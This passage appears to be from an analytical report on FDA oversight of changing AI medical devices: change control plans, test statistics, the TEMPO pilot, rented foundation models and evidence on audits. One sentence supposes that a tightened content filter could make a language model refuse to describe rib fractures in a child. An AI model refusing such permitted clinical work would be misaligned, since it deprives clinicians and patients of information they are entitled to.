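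If a company releases a significant change outside the plan without a new submission, the device would generally be both adulterated and misbranded, and FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction. The device would be adulterated because it lacks the required premarket approval, not because of a quality violation. A company can skip a planned change, or file an ordinary submission for it, without departing from its plan.

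If a new version fails its tests, the company must record the failure and must not release the version unless it can resolve the problem. FDA allows a second test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. For example, corrupted image files would be a fair reason to test again, but a disappointing score would not.

Revising the plan usually requires another submission. FDA accepts a Special 510(k) for some revisions but not for a new plan, so a company whose software is already on sale must file a fuller 510(k) to add a plan. If reviewers and the company cannot agree on a proposed plan, the company can withdraw it and FDA may still authorize the device.

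### Testing a retrained version against a floor

The X-ray company retrains its model and tests version 1.1 on a set that includes 400 X-rays showing a collapsed lung. The program flags 372 of them, a sensitivity of 93.0%, which is above the plan's minimum of 90%.

Because another sample of 400 images would have given a somewhat different score, the plan requires the lower 95% confidence bound to meet the floor. Version 1.1 has a bound of about 90.5%, so it passes. If it had flagged 364 images (91.0%), its bound would have been about 88% and it would have failed, even though its score was above the floor.

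The lower bound also depends on the number of positive cases. If the software had flagged 93 of 100 collapses, its sensitivity would still be 93.0%, but the lower bound would be about 87%. If a plan sets a floor without saying how many positive cases the test needs, or whether the floor applies to the sensitivity or to its lower bound, the company can make that choice after seeing the results.

Version 1.1 can pass the floor and still be worse than version 1.0. If version 1.0 had flagged 384 of the same 400 images, it would have missed 16 collapses, compared with 28 for version 1.1. The company therefore also needs to compare the two versions.

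### Why each version should face the authorized one

The choice of version to compare against makes a large difference over several updates. Suppose the plan sets a minimum for overall sensitivity but none for images from portable machines, and for those images requires only that a new version be at most one percentage point worse than the last. Over five updates, sensitivity on those images could fall by up to five points.

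| Version | Collapses found on portable images | Change from the previous version | Change from version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94% | | |
| 1.1 | 93% | −1 | −1 |
| 1.2 | 92% | −1 | −2 |
| 1.3 | 91% | −1 | −3 |
| 1.4 | 90% | −1 | −4 |
| 1.5 | 89% | −1 | −5 |

Every version passes and no single decision looks careless, but after five updates the program has lost five points. The rule would have stopped version 1.2 if the company had compared each version with 1.0, the version FDA reviewed.

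Comparing a new version only with the authorized one can also miss a decline from the version in use. If version 1.1 had improved to 97% on portable images, a version 1.2 at 93% would be within one point of version 1.0 but four points worse than the version hospitals were using. FDA therefore recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent one.

A one-point tolerance is also hard to check. If two equally good versions disagreed on 3% of positive cases, the company would need roughly 800 positive cases to have just a 50% chance of showing that the new version was no more than one point worse. Companies with smaller test sets have to accept wider margins. If each update could be up to three points worse than the previous version, five updates could lower performance by a total of 15 points.

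### The test set wears out

A company can best compare two versions by testing both on the same X-rays, since any difference in results then comes from the models. But a test set becomes less reliable as the company reuses it for every update.

Suppose the company trains 20 candidate models, each with a true detection rate of 90% for collapsed lungs, so that none should pass. Each model has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the models' luck were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be as high as 64%, and the best score would be about 93%. The real chance would be lower, because models trained on mostly the same images make many of the same mistakes. The company could release the best-scoring model with a validation record identical to that of a model that found 372 out of 400 as the only candidate tested.

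FDA asks the company to control access to the test data while it develops the model, and to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data. The guidance does not limit how many times a company may use a test set. The X-ray company could let only a separate team run the test, log every run, including failures, and add cases from new hospitals before each release. It could then report results on the old and new cases separately. A version that does much better on the old cases has probably benefited from repeated testing.

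The log would be the most useful of these records to an investigator, who could compare the number of runs with the number of releases without knowing anything about machine learning.

### How many devices have a plan

Most AI developers do not use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, counted 43 plans among 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The rate was higher in two other counts. The study of 2024 authorizations found 28 plans among 168 devices, and the consultancy Innolitics counted 30 among 295 in its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). Innolitics used AI to identify devices and warned that some numbers might be a little off.

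| Count | Period | AI devices | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics | 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10.2% |
| Innolitics | Second quarter of 2026 | 86 | 12 | 14.0% |

These figures are inconsistent. The 2024 and 2025 counts add up to 58 plans, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. A review of radiology devices, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 34 plans up to April 2026, 22 of them from 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, but the study covering 2024 found 15 in radiology that year. Part of the explanation may be that FDA's public database and the summaries of individual devices did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology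 devices. FDA could resolve the discrepancy by correcting its records. Until then, the share of devices with a plan can only be put at roughly between one in 20 and one in six.

Dabek and colleagues called the low use of predetermined change control plans a possible missed opportunity. They found that companies with different levels of experience could get plans authorized, and concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

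Several barriers probably discourage companies from submitting plans. Lawyers at a May 2025 conference warned companies not to underestimate the time a plan takes (Eglovitch, *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs*, 2025). The company has to design tests for models it has not built, and it gains nothing from the plan if it never retrains. FDA recommends discussing proposed plans with reviewers before submission, but Ropes & Gray thought the reviewers' advice might vary between companies and discourage some from trying. Instead of submitting a plan, a company can wait until it has a change to make and file a Special 510(k). Innolitics counted 12 of each in the second quarter of 2026. A company that can decide for itself that a retrained model is not a significant change also has little reason to promise FDA a demanding test.

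### What the plans cover and what the public can read

Most planned changes to radiology devices involve retraining on new data, supporting more equipment, or optimizing the algorithm. These changes are fairly modest and close to the examples in FDA's guidance.

Hospitals see only a summary of each plan. Of the 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% had a public list of changes, 83% described the protocol, 74% explained how the company would notify users, and 72% mentioned an impact assessment. Among those with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, and a third on messages in the program. Only 30% planned to contact users directly. A radiologist is unlikely to reread the instructions for a program used every day, so labeling alone seems a poor way to report that a model has changed.

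The radiology review scored each plan's public documentation from 0 to 8 and found an average of 5, with some plans scoring 0. The public summaries described no continuous performance monitoring and no drift thresholds that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital cannot tell whether the company will notice if the program performs worse on the hospital's new X-ray machines.

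### An update made under a plan

These studies all cover devices only up to authorization. They do not count the updates companies later made or compare complaints and recalls before and after those updates.

Fibresolve, a program from the California company IMVARIA, reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. FDA authorized it with a predetermined change control plan in 2024. In a rare public account of an update, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares version 2 with the authorized version 1. IMVARIA is among the study's listed affiliations. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it uses version 1 when any of these is missing.

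Both versions analyzed the same 300 scans, 83 of them from patients with the disease. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 (44.6%) and version 1 identified 34 (41.0%). Version 2 produced 26 false positives among the other 217 patients, and version 1 produced 29. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance, and the study describes the improvement as modest.

The protocol allowed version 2 to be up to ten percentage points worse, which is a wide margin for a program that finds 41% of cases. It also required the company to show that sensitivity exceeded 30% and specificity exceeded 80%. With only 83 patients, the sensitivity floor was in practice harder to pass than the ten-point margin, so it gave patients more protection.

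The 300 scans were collected between 2005 and 2018 and had already supported the authorization of version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the study is not an independent validation, but argue that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. Reusing the scans is reasonable for one update, especially since no patient in the set was also in the training data. It becomes less reasonable with each further update, and an outsider would want to know how many candidate models had been tested on them.

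The protocol also compares performance in patient subgroups with that of "the prior version". If the company tests version 3 against version 2 under this rule, small losses in one subgroup could accumulate across updates.

The study shows that a company can carry out a planned change and publish the results, but not how version 2 performs in hospitals that use it. No study appears to have followed patients before and after an update made under a plan.

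### Other countries' plans

Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published five joint principles for predetermined change control plans in 2023. Under these principles, a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and written with the device's whole life in mind. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the principles require developers to define anticipated changes clearly and verifiably. They set no limit on how much worse a new version may be, and do not specify which version to compare it with.

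Canada's 2025 guidance on machine learning devices is close to the American approach. A developer can include a plan in its license application. Once Health Canada has authorized the plan, the developer can make the listed changes without the license amendment that a significant change to a class III or IV device would otherwise need. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) included change plans in the medical software reform program it set out in 2022. It named its work on changing AI models Project Ship of Theseus.

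Japan's IDATEN scheme, in place since 2020, also covers devices without AI. The regulator confirms a company's plan of future changes, and the company then notifies the regulator of each change instead of applying for a new approval. This helps oversight because the authorities know when an update is happening. FDA generally gets no such notice for a 510(k) device, and would have to inspect the company or wait for its next submission to find out how many versions it had released. A short notice of each update would take developers little effort and would give researchers the number of versions released, which all the American studies lack.

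*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act exempts changes determined in advance from a new assessment but does not specify how much detail developers must give about them. European developers may therefore borrow from the American guidance, which is more detailed.

### The unfinished guidance on the life cycle

FDA's main advice on AI devices is in two documents. The guidance on change plans is final. The broader guidance, on how to develop, test and describe an AI device from the start, has been a draft since January 2025, though FDA has made finishing it a priority, as Taylor reported.

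Baumhardt thought FDA should ideally have finished the life-cycle document before the guidance on change plans, because the change plan guidance contains much basic advice on data and model development that a company would expect to find in the life-cycle document.

The order affects developers that want a plan now, because an authorized plan commits the company to the test methods written in it, and changing those methods will usually require another submission. If the final life-cycle guidance recommends a different way to build a test set, the X-ray company could adopt it at once for its next product, but it would have to ask FDA to revise the plan before using it for updates to this one.

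## Generative AI devices, the TEMPO pilot and outside model suppliers

A predetermined change control plan works when FDA has reviewed the first version of a device and the developer decides when its model changes. Some newer products do not meet these conditions. Through a 2026 pilot called TEMPO, FDA lets selected companies offer software to patients before any marketing review. Generative AI devices write text or hold conversations instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers, and many of their developers rent a foundation model from another company, which can change or withdraw it.

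### How TEMPO works

FDA announced the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot on December 5, 2025 (Newberger, 2025, *You Better Move Fast*). It accompanies ACCESS, a model in which Medicare makes recurring payments to organizations that manage patients' chronic conditions. The payments reward measurable improvements in health instead of individual services, and the first group of organizations began in July 2026.

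A company normally needs FDA authorization before offering a device to treat these conditions, but in the pilot it can ask FDA for enforcement discretion instead. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the requirements the agency might not enforce include premarket authorization, the rules on investigational devices, and the rules on informed consent and ethics review boards. Organizations in ACCESS must still get enhanced consent from patients before using a TEMPO device, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. The discretion covers only care that ACCESS is expected to pay for, so a company needs authorization to offer the same device for the same purpose elsewhere.

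FDA will consider a device that meets these conditions:

- The company is based in the United States and keeps its device records at an FDA-registered facility there.
- FDA has not already authorized the device for the proposed use.
- The device is ready, or nearly ready, for patients.
- Clinicians supervise the outpatient treatment in which patients use it.
- It presents no potential for serious risk to patients.
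- It treats one of the conditions ACCESS covers, such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression or anxiety.

FDA groups the conditions into four areas and expects to select up to about ten companies in each, or 40 in all. It began taking applications on January 2 and has not set a closing date. The fictional X-ray program would not qualify because ACCESS does not cover collapsed lungs.

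In return, each company must collect data on patient outcomes and report them to FDA. The agency expects participants to use these data in an ordinary marketing submission later, and it discusses the timetable with each company.

### The first four companies

By August 21, FDA had selected four companies, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*.

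| Company | Selected | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | July 22 | Glucose Health Program: shows patients and clinicians glucose and nutrition data with AI insights, and helps to screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence | August 5 | HypertensionOS: helps to manage high blood pressure |
| SonderMind | By August 21 | Phone app for adults aged 22 or older with moderate depression or anxiety, used alongside therapy or medication |
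| Limbic | By August 21 | Unpacked: an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone |

Limbic's agent holds scheduled 20-minute sessions under clinicians' oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Dexcom's software takes a more cautious approach and flags patterns for clinicians to consider, according to Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026).

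The two mental health products are borderline cases of "no serious risk". MedTech Dive reported that people with suicidal thoughts, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder should not use SonderMind's app. But a patient who has none of these at enrollment may become suicidal a month later. Whether the app or a clinician detects this, and what happens next, depends largely on procedures in the company's quality system.

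### What FDA asks about the developer

In one answer on the pilot's web page, FDA writes that, in general, participating "manufacturers would have a compliant QMS to ensure patient safety." But it also allows for companies that comply with only part of the quality regulation, or none of it, and that ask FDA not to enforce some of its requirements during the pilot. FDA "does not intend to request detailed QMS documentation" while it evaluates and selects participants.

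FDA suggests that candidates say whether their quality systems comply with its requirements and, if not, which requirements they want waived. At selection, FDA therefore relies mostly on the company's own account. The agency generally expects participants to register and list their devices, and says it chose American companies partly to make inspections and access to records easier. FDA could therefore inspect a participant, but it has not made an inspection a condition of starting.

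The table compares what FDA would see before the first patient uses a device under TEMPO, the two main ordinary routes, and the abandoned Pre-Cert plan.

| Route | Evidence about the product | Evidence about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Class III approval | Full submission | Ordinarily an inspection |
| 510(k) | Full submission | Normally none |
| Pre-Cert (planned) | Short review or none | Appraisal lasting two to five days |
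| TEMPO | Data on safety and reasons to expect a benefit | The company's description of its quality system |

TEMPO participants get a lighter product review, as certified companies would have under Pre-Cert, but FDA does not appraise the companies first. The pilot's protections are its small size, the exclusion of high-risk devices, supervision by clinicians, and participants' reports, which FDA suggests might come every six months.

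FDA had already inspected at least one developer, Dexcom, a long-established maker of glucose sensors. In March 2025 it sent Dexcom a warning letter about faults in its manufacturing and quality system. The letter concerned the sensors, not the new program, but it shows that even experienced companies need checking. FDA may have no inspection history for a young company that has never sold a device.

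### For and against the pilot

FDA and Medicare officials argue that TEMPO will produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. In FDA's announcement of the first participant, Michelle Tarver, who heads the device center, said the aim was to meet patients where they are and generate real-world evidence. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told City AM that the shortage of mental health professionals particularly affects older adults, who are under-represented in psychotherapy. An imperfect program may well be better than a long wait for a patient who would otherwise get no therapy.

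FDA asks TEMPO candidates for data showing that their devices are adequately safe. It has not yet evaluated the devices' effectiveness for the uses in the pilot, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) criticizes the government for letting medical AI "reach patients first and prove its safety later." This criticism overstates the case on safety but is accurate about benefit.

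The pilot's data may not answer that question either. FDA suggests that companies propose performance goals and a statistical analysis plan, but its list does not include a comparison group. People often enroll in a blood pressure program after an unusually high reading, and the next reading tends to be lower whatever they do. Depression also often eases with time. A company could therefore meet its goals with software that has no effect, and Medicare would pay for the improvement. Comparing users with similar ACCESS patients who do not use the device would make the results far more convincing.

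FDA's public list gives each device's intended use and contraindications, but not its software version, the supplier of any underlying model, or the quality requirements that FDA has agreed not to enforce. If a voice agent's behavior changes halfway through the pilot, outsiders will have trouble telling which version produced which results.

### Controlling a supplier that shares little

Suppose the X-ray company develops a second product, which drafts a radiologist's report for each image. It builds the part that reads X-rays but rents the language model that writes the text. That model runs on the supplier's servers, and the company sends it requests over the internet.

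ISO 13485 makes the X-ray company responsible for what it buys. The company must choose suppliers by set criteria, including how the purchased product affects the device, and re-evaluate them later. It must specify what it is buying and check what it receives. Where applicable, the supplier must agree in writing to tell the company about any changes that affect those specifications. If the company learns of a change, it must work out whether the change affects its device.

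IEC 62304 has rules for "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), which is off-the-shelf software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device, or software without adequate development records. A rented language model fits both descriptions. The device developer has to identify the component's exact version. For software in classes B and C, it must also state what the component has to do and review any list of known faults that the supplier publishes. The developer's maintenance plan must cover upgrades, patches and obsolescence of the component.

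These rules suit a code library much better than a rented model.

| Requirement | Code library | Rented language model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | Version number and a copy of the code | A name, with no copy to check it against |
| Review known faults | Public list of bugs | General account of weaknesses, probably with little on chest X-rays |
| Get notice of changes | The company decides when to update | The supplier decides, and may not announce every change to its servers or filters |
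| Plan for obsolescence | The old copy keeps working | The program stops on the retirement date |

The supplier also controls model behavior that matters clinically. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusals, content policies, output formatting and version control among the things a foundation model may influence. A supplier could tighten its policy on violent content without thinking of it as a change to a medical device, and the model might then refuse to describe rib fractures in a child, which can indicate abuse.

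Developers often know little about how a foundation model was built. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, warns that limited information about a model's architecture, training methods and data can make it hard for manufacturers to ensure quality and safety. A manufacturer's own test may also be unreliable if it uses public cases, because the supplier may have trained the model on them.

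FDA cannot easily fill this gap by inspecting the supplier. Its quality regulation does not apply to companies that make only components, though FDA encourages them to consider following it. An investigator can still ask the X-ray company for its supplier evaluation, contract and test records. A small developer also has little bargaining power over a supplier with thousands of other customers.

### Fixed versions and retirement dates

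The simplest precaution is for the company to pin the model by requesting one dated version instead of whichever is newest. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to dated versions. If the X-ray company used a general name that always points to the latest model, the supplier could replace the model and the company would have made a design change without knowing it.

Pinning a model version does not prevent changes in the systems that run it. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had intermittently degraded its Claude models' answers over the preceding weeks, though it had not replaced the models. A customer using a pinned version could have received worse answers with no change in the version name.

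Suppliers also eventually retire pinned versions. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. That August it announced that it would retire two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, the newer of which was about a year old. Amazon, which sells access to several companies' models through its Bedrock service, promised at the time to keep each model for at least 12 months after launch and to give at least six months' notice before withdrawing it.

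These notice periods are short by the standards of device regulation. If moving to a new model needs a new 510(k), with its median wait of 151 days, a company with 60 days' notice would probably lose its product for at least three months, even if it filed on the first day, and hospitals might have to go without it. With six months' notice, the company would have about a month to test the replacement and write the submission.

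A contract can give the X-ray company firmer commitments than a published policy, which the supplier can usually revise. The company could ask for a year's notice before a model is retired, notice of changes to safety filters, and help with investigations. It would need that help if a hospital reported a dangerous draft after the model's retirement, because it could no longer run the same X-ray through the same model. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as Anthropic exists. This makes such a test possible in principle, but Anthropic did not promise customers access to the weights.

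A company can avoid most of these problems by using a model whose weights it can download. It can then record a digital fingerprint of the weights, keep a copy and run the model for as long as it likes. It still may not know what data the supplier used for training, and it has to run the servers and fix security problems itself. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a device that must behave the same way for years.

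### Re-testing to detect unannounced changes

The company can also test a rented model repeatedly. In October 2024, the consultancy Innolitics asked FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect unannounced changes to a cloud supplier's model. Innolitics describes the exchange in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

A nightly test is good at detecting that something has changed, because the cases stay the same, but it is less good at showing whether the change matters. Suppose the X-ray company has 200 test cases, and for months the model makes serious errors in 4 of the drafts. One night it makes 8, with 6 new errors and 2 old ones gone. The error rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but if the old and new models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur about 29% of the time. The company would have reason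 to investigate, but it would need a much larger test to decide whether to switch the program off.

Re-testing also doesn't prevent the supplier from changing the model. The company may find out in the morning that hospitals used a different model all night, so it needs a procedure specifying who can suspend the program and what radiologists should do without it.

Finally, a company can limit what the model is allowed to do. In December 2025, FDA cleared a device from UpDoc that includes a language model. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, meaning fixed rules. Changing the model in such a device might make the conversation worse but should not alter the rules that determine care. Developers can't always use this design, because some products, such as programs that draft reports, exist to generate text.

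Pinning the model version prevents most unexpected changes, a contract gives the company time to respond, re-testing detects changes the supplier did not announce, and a narrow design limits the harm a change can do. Re-testing is the only one of these that a small company can always do without the supplier's cooperation, and it produces records that an investigator can read.

### FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

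On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions. The paper is not guidance, and the agency did not address whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain would rank high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive.

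Developers would then test the finished device on standardized tasks and confirm its performance in more realistic settings. They might run it on past patients' data, run it in a hospital without showing anyone its output, or test it with actors playing patients. Higher-risk devices would need more evidence, but not every device would need a prospective clinical study.

FDA wants the developer to test the device as patients and clinicians will use it, not just the foundation model. This makes sense because the instructions, filters and data around a model affect its answers. It also leaves the full burden of proof on the device company.

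FDA is considering a range of approaches to later changes, from a record in the company's quality system to authorization before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Change control plans are one possible mechanism. The agency also asked how developers should detect and evaluate changes a supplier makes to its model, and mentioned contracts and technical controls as options, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

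A plan that covers a change of supplier model would be hard to write, because the X-ray company cannot describe a model that does not exist yet in the way it can describe its own planned retraining. It could set strict tests for any replacement, with enough cases and with pass marks fixed in advance, but FDA has not said whether that would be specific enough.

### A file that the device company may never read

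FDA's most novel idea is a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". Suppliers can already give FDA confidential information in a master file, which reviewers can use when they assess another company's device. Under this idea, a model supplier would describe its model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in health care and results for different patient groups, and would commit to announcing updates. Device companies could refer to the file with the supplier's permission.

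Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that FDA would not be authorizing the model by accepting the file, and that device companies would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective. The arrangement is possible under the current program. Innolitics writes that FDA suggested it in 2024, in the minutes of a meeting about a model used as a component.

The main attraction of a master file is that suppliers could inform FDA without revealing secrets to customers or competitors. Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that with generative AI "we're moving past a place where you can really see completely under the hood." A master file would let reviewers see more than they can now. One file could also serve many devices, so reviewers would not have to ask each device company questions that only the supplier can answer.

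But the confidentiality that might persuade suppliers to take part also makes the file less useful for quality systems. If the file records that the model often confuses left and right in long reports, an FDA reviewer would know this but the X-ray company might not. The company would still have to evaluate its supplier, write a risk file and design tests. A master file would work better if it came with a shorter version for device companies that covered known failures, planned updates and retirement dates. None of these need reveal how the supplier built the model.

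Suppliers may also see little reason to join. FDA acknowledged in its question on the subject that they have "limited incentive to disclose." Innolitics thinks openness could become a selling point. That is plausible if several suppliers compete for medical customers, but medical devices are probably a small part of a large model supplier's business.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

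FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale if the developer monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring options include repeating the original tests at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift. FDA asked whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision.

Innolitics calls this the most important idea in the paper and has argued for it since 2024. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues after the model changes and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to companies that would benefit, but it is right that a study before sale covers only one version, which matters especially when a supplier may replace the model within a year or two.

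However, sampling finds rare errors slowly. Suppose hospitals use the X-ray company's report program 10,000 times a week, one draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, and clinicians review 50 random drafts a week. The reviewers would find a dangerous error about once every 20 weeks, and in that time hospitals would have received about 200 drafts containing one. Radiologists should catch many of these errors before signing the reports, but a program that patients use directly may have no such check.

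Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubted that FDA would go through with the trade. She wrote that the agency has accepted the principle for other devices in existing guidance but has been reluctant to apply it. She also noted that the 2026 quality regulation requires new verification after release when the design changes, but a generative device can get worse without any deliberate design change. FDA may therefore need to update the regulation as well.

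Lenz also raised a more basic problem. Companies are supposed to derive pass marks from design requirements, but FDA does not explain how to write requirements for software whose output varies. The X-ray company can require its first program to flag 90% of small collapses, but a requirement that "the report shall be accurate" cannot be tested in the same way. It might instead require that no more than 1% of drafts omit a finding that three radiologists consider urgent, and write similar rules for invented findings and confusing wording. An investigator could then compare the tests with the requirements.

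### What commenters told FDA

By the time comments closed on October 19, FDA had received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups wanted developers, not doctors, to be accountable for these devices. According to Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, also called for manufacturer accountability and supported change control plans and the two risk scales. It asked FDA to compare devices with the care patients would realistically get without them, which in some rural areas may be none.

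Generative AI devices often have two developers, the device company and the outside model supplier. The law holds the device company responsible even though the supplier controls much of what can go wrong. If the supplier will not accept contractual duties, the device company carries a risk it cannot fully manage. The company can decline to use that supplier, and FDA could reasonably expect it to do so for high-risk uses.

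The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model suppliers, supported the two scales but wanted objective criteria for placing a device on them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it warned that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around categories instead of actual risk. It also preferred tests of specific tasks to broad claims that a device is "competent". This is good advice for quality systems, because a company can trace a test of one task back to a written requirement.

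When FDA earlier asked how to measure AI devices' performance in use, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules, MedTech Dive reported. Companies that want less evidence required before sale will find it hard to oppose more reporting afterwards, since that reporting is supposed to make up for the missing evidence.

Formal policy may be years away. Covington points out that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. FDA began authorizing change control plans in 2020, before Congress gave it specific power to do so. It may likewise decide how to treat rented models one device at a time, and publish only summaries of its reasoning.

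## Studies of whether inspections, audits and certificates work

Inspections, audits and certificates are all based on the assumption that checking how a company works makes its products safer. The Pre-Cert pilot did not test this assumption. Researchers have tested parts of it, though rarely on medical software. The study with the strongest design is about the auditors of a group of Indian factories, mostly textile plants.

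### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures the wastewater and smoke. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, just as a device company chooses and pays its notified body. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study that, with the state regulator's help, changed this arrangement for some factories and kept it for others.

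They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that fell under the rule and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
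- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more than inaccurate ones.

Near the end, the engineers repeated readings at some of the factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory as compliant. These factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant would cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the samples.

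The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the factories the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Part of the average effect also comes from a few very dirty factories under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

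The four changes were tested together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to device audits

Other audit markets have the same conflict of interest. In every one that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor.

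Gujarat's old system also had safeguards like those on European notified bodies. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. False reporting was still widespread. This is a reason not to rely on Europe's safeguards alone, although European authorities probably enforce them more strictly.

The market for device audits, however, differs from the one in Gujarat, where auditors competed on price and needed to please their clients. Notified bodies are scarce enough that companies have waited more than a year for a certificate, so a notified body that loses one client can easily find another. Duflo and colleagues also expect auditors to behave better in markets with a few well-known firms, but they add that such markets still need supervision, as American experience with financial auditors and rating agencies shows.

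A pollution reading is also easier to check than a quality system. If a second audit team visited the fictional X-ray company and disagreed with the first about whether a corrective action was adequate, nobody could be certain which team was right. A repeat check needs something measurable. For AI software, an engineer could run the model file from a hospital's server on test images that the company has never seen. If the validation report gave a sensitivity of 93% and the engineer measured 84%, the auditor would have to explain why they accepted the report.

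The Gujarat factories cleaned up because the regulator cut off the worst offenders' electricity. Honest audits of device companies would probably achieve much less if regulators did not act on them.

The regulators behind MDSAP could repeat part of the experiment fairly cheaply. Canada makes the audit compulsory, so companies that sell there cannot easily refuse to take part. The regulators could assign auditors to a random sample of companies for a full three-year cycle, long enough for the auditors to learn the business. They could then compare those auditors' grades with the grades given by auditors the companies chose. If the assigned auditors found many more failures of grade 4 or 5, the regulators would know roughly how much leniency the present system produces.

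### Surprise inspections and bad verdicts at drug plants

FDA's investigators do not depend on the companies they inspect for pay, but they may depend on those companies for a truthful picture of the plant. FDA has traditionally given drug plants in India and China weeks or months of notice before an inspection. It later ran a pilot of unannounced inspections in India.

George Ball of Indiana University, a former manager at two medical product companies, described the results in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025). His team compared the classifications that the same plants received before and during the pilot. When inspectors came without notice, the odds that a plant received the worst classification, "official action indicated", rose by nearly 250%. If a plant's chance of that classification had been 10%, it would rise to about 28%.

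Each plant is compared with itself, so permanent differences between plants cannot explain this result. Something else could have changed between visits, such as the strictness of the investigators. This is still better evidence than either side has offered in the European dispute over unannounced audits, and it supports keeping them. Unlike PIP, a software company has no barrels to hide, but it could use three weeks of notice to write up design reviews that never took place.

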